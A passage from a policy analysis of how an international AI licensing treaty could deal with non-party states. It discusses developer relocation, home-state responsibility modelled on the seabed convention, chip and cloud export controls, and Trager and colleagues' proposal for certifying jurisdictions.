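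A threat to leave may also be enough. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while state officials examined the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave and stayed. Lancieri and colleagues add that companies can share the gains from relocation with the state that receives them. They cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. A country that wants data center investment like Malaysia has received could compete similarly, by staying out of the treaty or by joining but keeping its own law weak.

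Moves that change only a developer's legal home are easier to deal with. American tax law continues to treat a company as American after it moves its legal home abroad if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new parent company. A licensing treaty could likewise keep the old home state responsible until the developer's owners and managers had really changed.

### A license from another connected state

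The dumping-permit rule already makes the developer's home state responsible when training takes place in a non-party state. If the home state is also a non-party, a treaty could pass the duty to a member state where an affiliate directs the work or, if there is none, to the member state whose company owns the data center or rents out the chips.

Article 139 of the seabed convention provides a basis for this. It makes members responsible for ensuring that their nationals, and companies they or their nationals effectively control, follow the convention's seabed rules. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019) reproduces the article. In Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining*, the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition urges governments to act now to stop their companies and nationals from helping unilateral mining "in any way".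 Canada and Switzerland both belong to the convention. Canada could act against The Metals Company's parent, and Switzerland could act against Allseas, the offshore contractor that supplies The Metals Company's mining ship.

This remedy works well against a small non-party that hosts foreign developers, because the developer, its parent or its cloud provider will usually be based in a member state. It requires the states where these companies are based to join the treaty and apply their laws abroad. If the United States stays out, the remedy covers very little frontier development, since the leading American developers have their parent companies, most of their staff and most of their chips there. Britain could license work that Google DeepMind directs from London, but Google could move that work to California.

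### Withholding chips and cloud services

Members could also refuse to supply non-parties with the hardware for large training runs. The United States showed with its remote-access rule of November 2026 that a supplier state can require a license for chips already abroad. A treaty could apply a similar rule to any non-party that has no licensing law. To avoid cutting off hospitals and universities, members could allow each customer up to about 760 H100s, which is roughly the level in the American rule and too few for a frontier training run.

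Such controls depend on a few governments. American companies design most of the leading chips, Taiwan manufactures them, South Korea makes much of their memory, and the Netherlands supplies the machines that print their finest circuits. If one of these refuses to sell and another sells instead, the refusal fails. Existing export-control groups therefore have a "no undercut" policy, under which members do not sell what another member has refused. Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot join most treaties, so the drafters would need a special arrangement for it, like the one that lets it belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a separate customs territory.

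Stopping chip shipments also works slowly. A non-party that already had 300,000 H100s could train a model with 10^27 FLOP without buying another chip. According to Finke, a likely reason for members to leave an agreement that limits training is that a non-party has acquired enough chips to catch up. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice for withdrawal. Members would therefore want to stop the shipments while the non-party was still far behind.

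Chip controls could be very effective if the United States joined the treaty. If it stayed outside, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from it. None of them is likely to do that, because they depend on the United States for security and use its technology to make these products. China would also be harder to restrict than most non-parties, because it makes its own AI chips, though not yet enough to replace Nvidia's.

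### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed proposal for dealing with states outside the treaty. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or models. The organization would check whether a state had adopted the agreed minimum standards and could enforce them. Participating states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and stop exporting specialized chips to those states.

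Certification could address weak laws inside the group as well as missing laws outside it. A state that put the standards into law but never inspected anyone would fail certification. Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could require three kinds of license: for developing and deploying models above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, for companies that train with large amounts of compute, and for data centers with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centers could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would supervise the companies, which keeps technical secrets within the country, and a small state could ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf.

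Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version. After some lead time, a state could be certified only if its own law included the trade restrictions. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes a new political decision, and each government would prefer that another bear the burden. In this version, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

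Trager and colleagues base their model on aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of states with weak controls on money laundering, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This is good evidence that the threat of exclusion changes laws, though Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to establish whether it reduces crime. They also cite a fall in aviation accidents since 1944, but this is weaker support because aircraft improved greatly over the same period.

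The import ban is the most doubtful part. A car's software may include code that an engineer wrote with a model from an uncertified state, and nothing in the finished car would reveal it. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, faced the same problem. It restricts trade in those chemicals with non-parties, but in 1993 its members concluded that they could not feasibly ban imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them. AI treaty members would do better to ban the sale of the uncertified model, including access over the internet. That would not stop people from downloading published weights.

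A narrower ban would also be easier to defend under trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that WTO rules allow restrictions necessary to protect life and health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism, and separately allow measures for essential security. To decide whether a restriction is necessary, a tribunal would weigh how much it helps and whether a less restrictive one is reasonably available. A ban on every product involving an uncertified model would probably fail that test if banning only the model did nearly as much good.

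Certification depends more on large markets than on chip makers. If the United States stayed outside but the EU, Japan, Britain and India took part, they could still threaten an American developer's foreign sales. That threat might persuade a company that earns most of its revenue abroad, but it would carry much less weight with one that relies mainly on American customers and government contracts. Trager and colleagues warn that, in the stronger version, the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that makes the trade restrictions voluntary again or ends the agreement.

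Members should also let a state qualify without joining the treaty. The Montreal Protocol allows trade with a non-party that its members find to be in full compliance, and Trager and colleagues note that their system would not require states to grant it specific powers by treaty. A US government that rejected global control of AI could then keep its companies' access to foreign markets by passing its own adequate licensing law. This would also help members defend against a WTO complaint, since they would be excluding models for being unlicensed rather than for coming from a state that had declined to sign.
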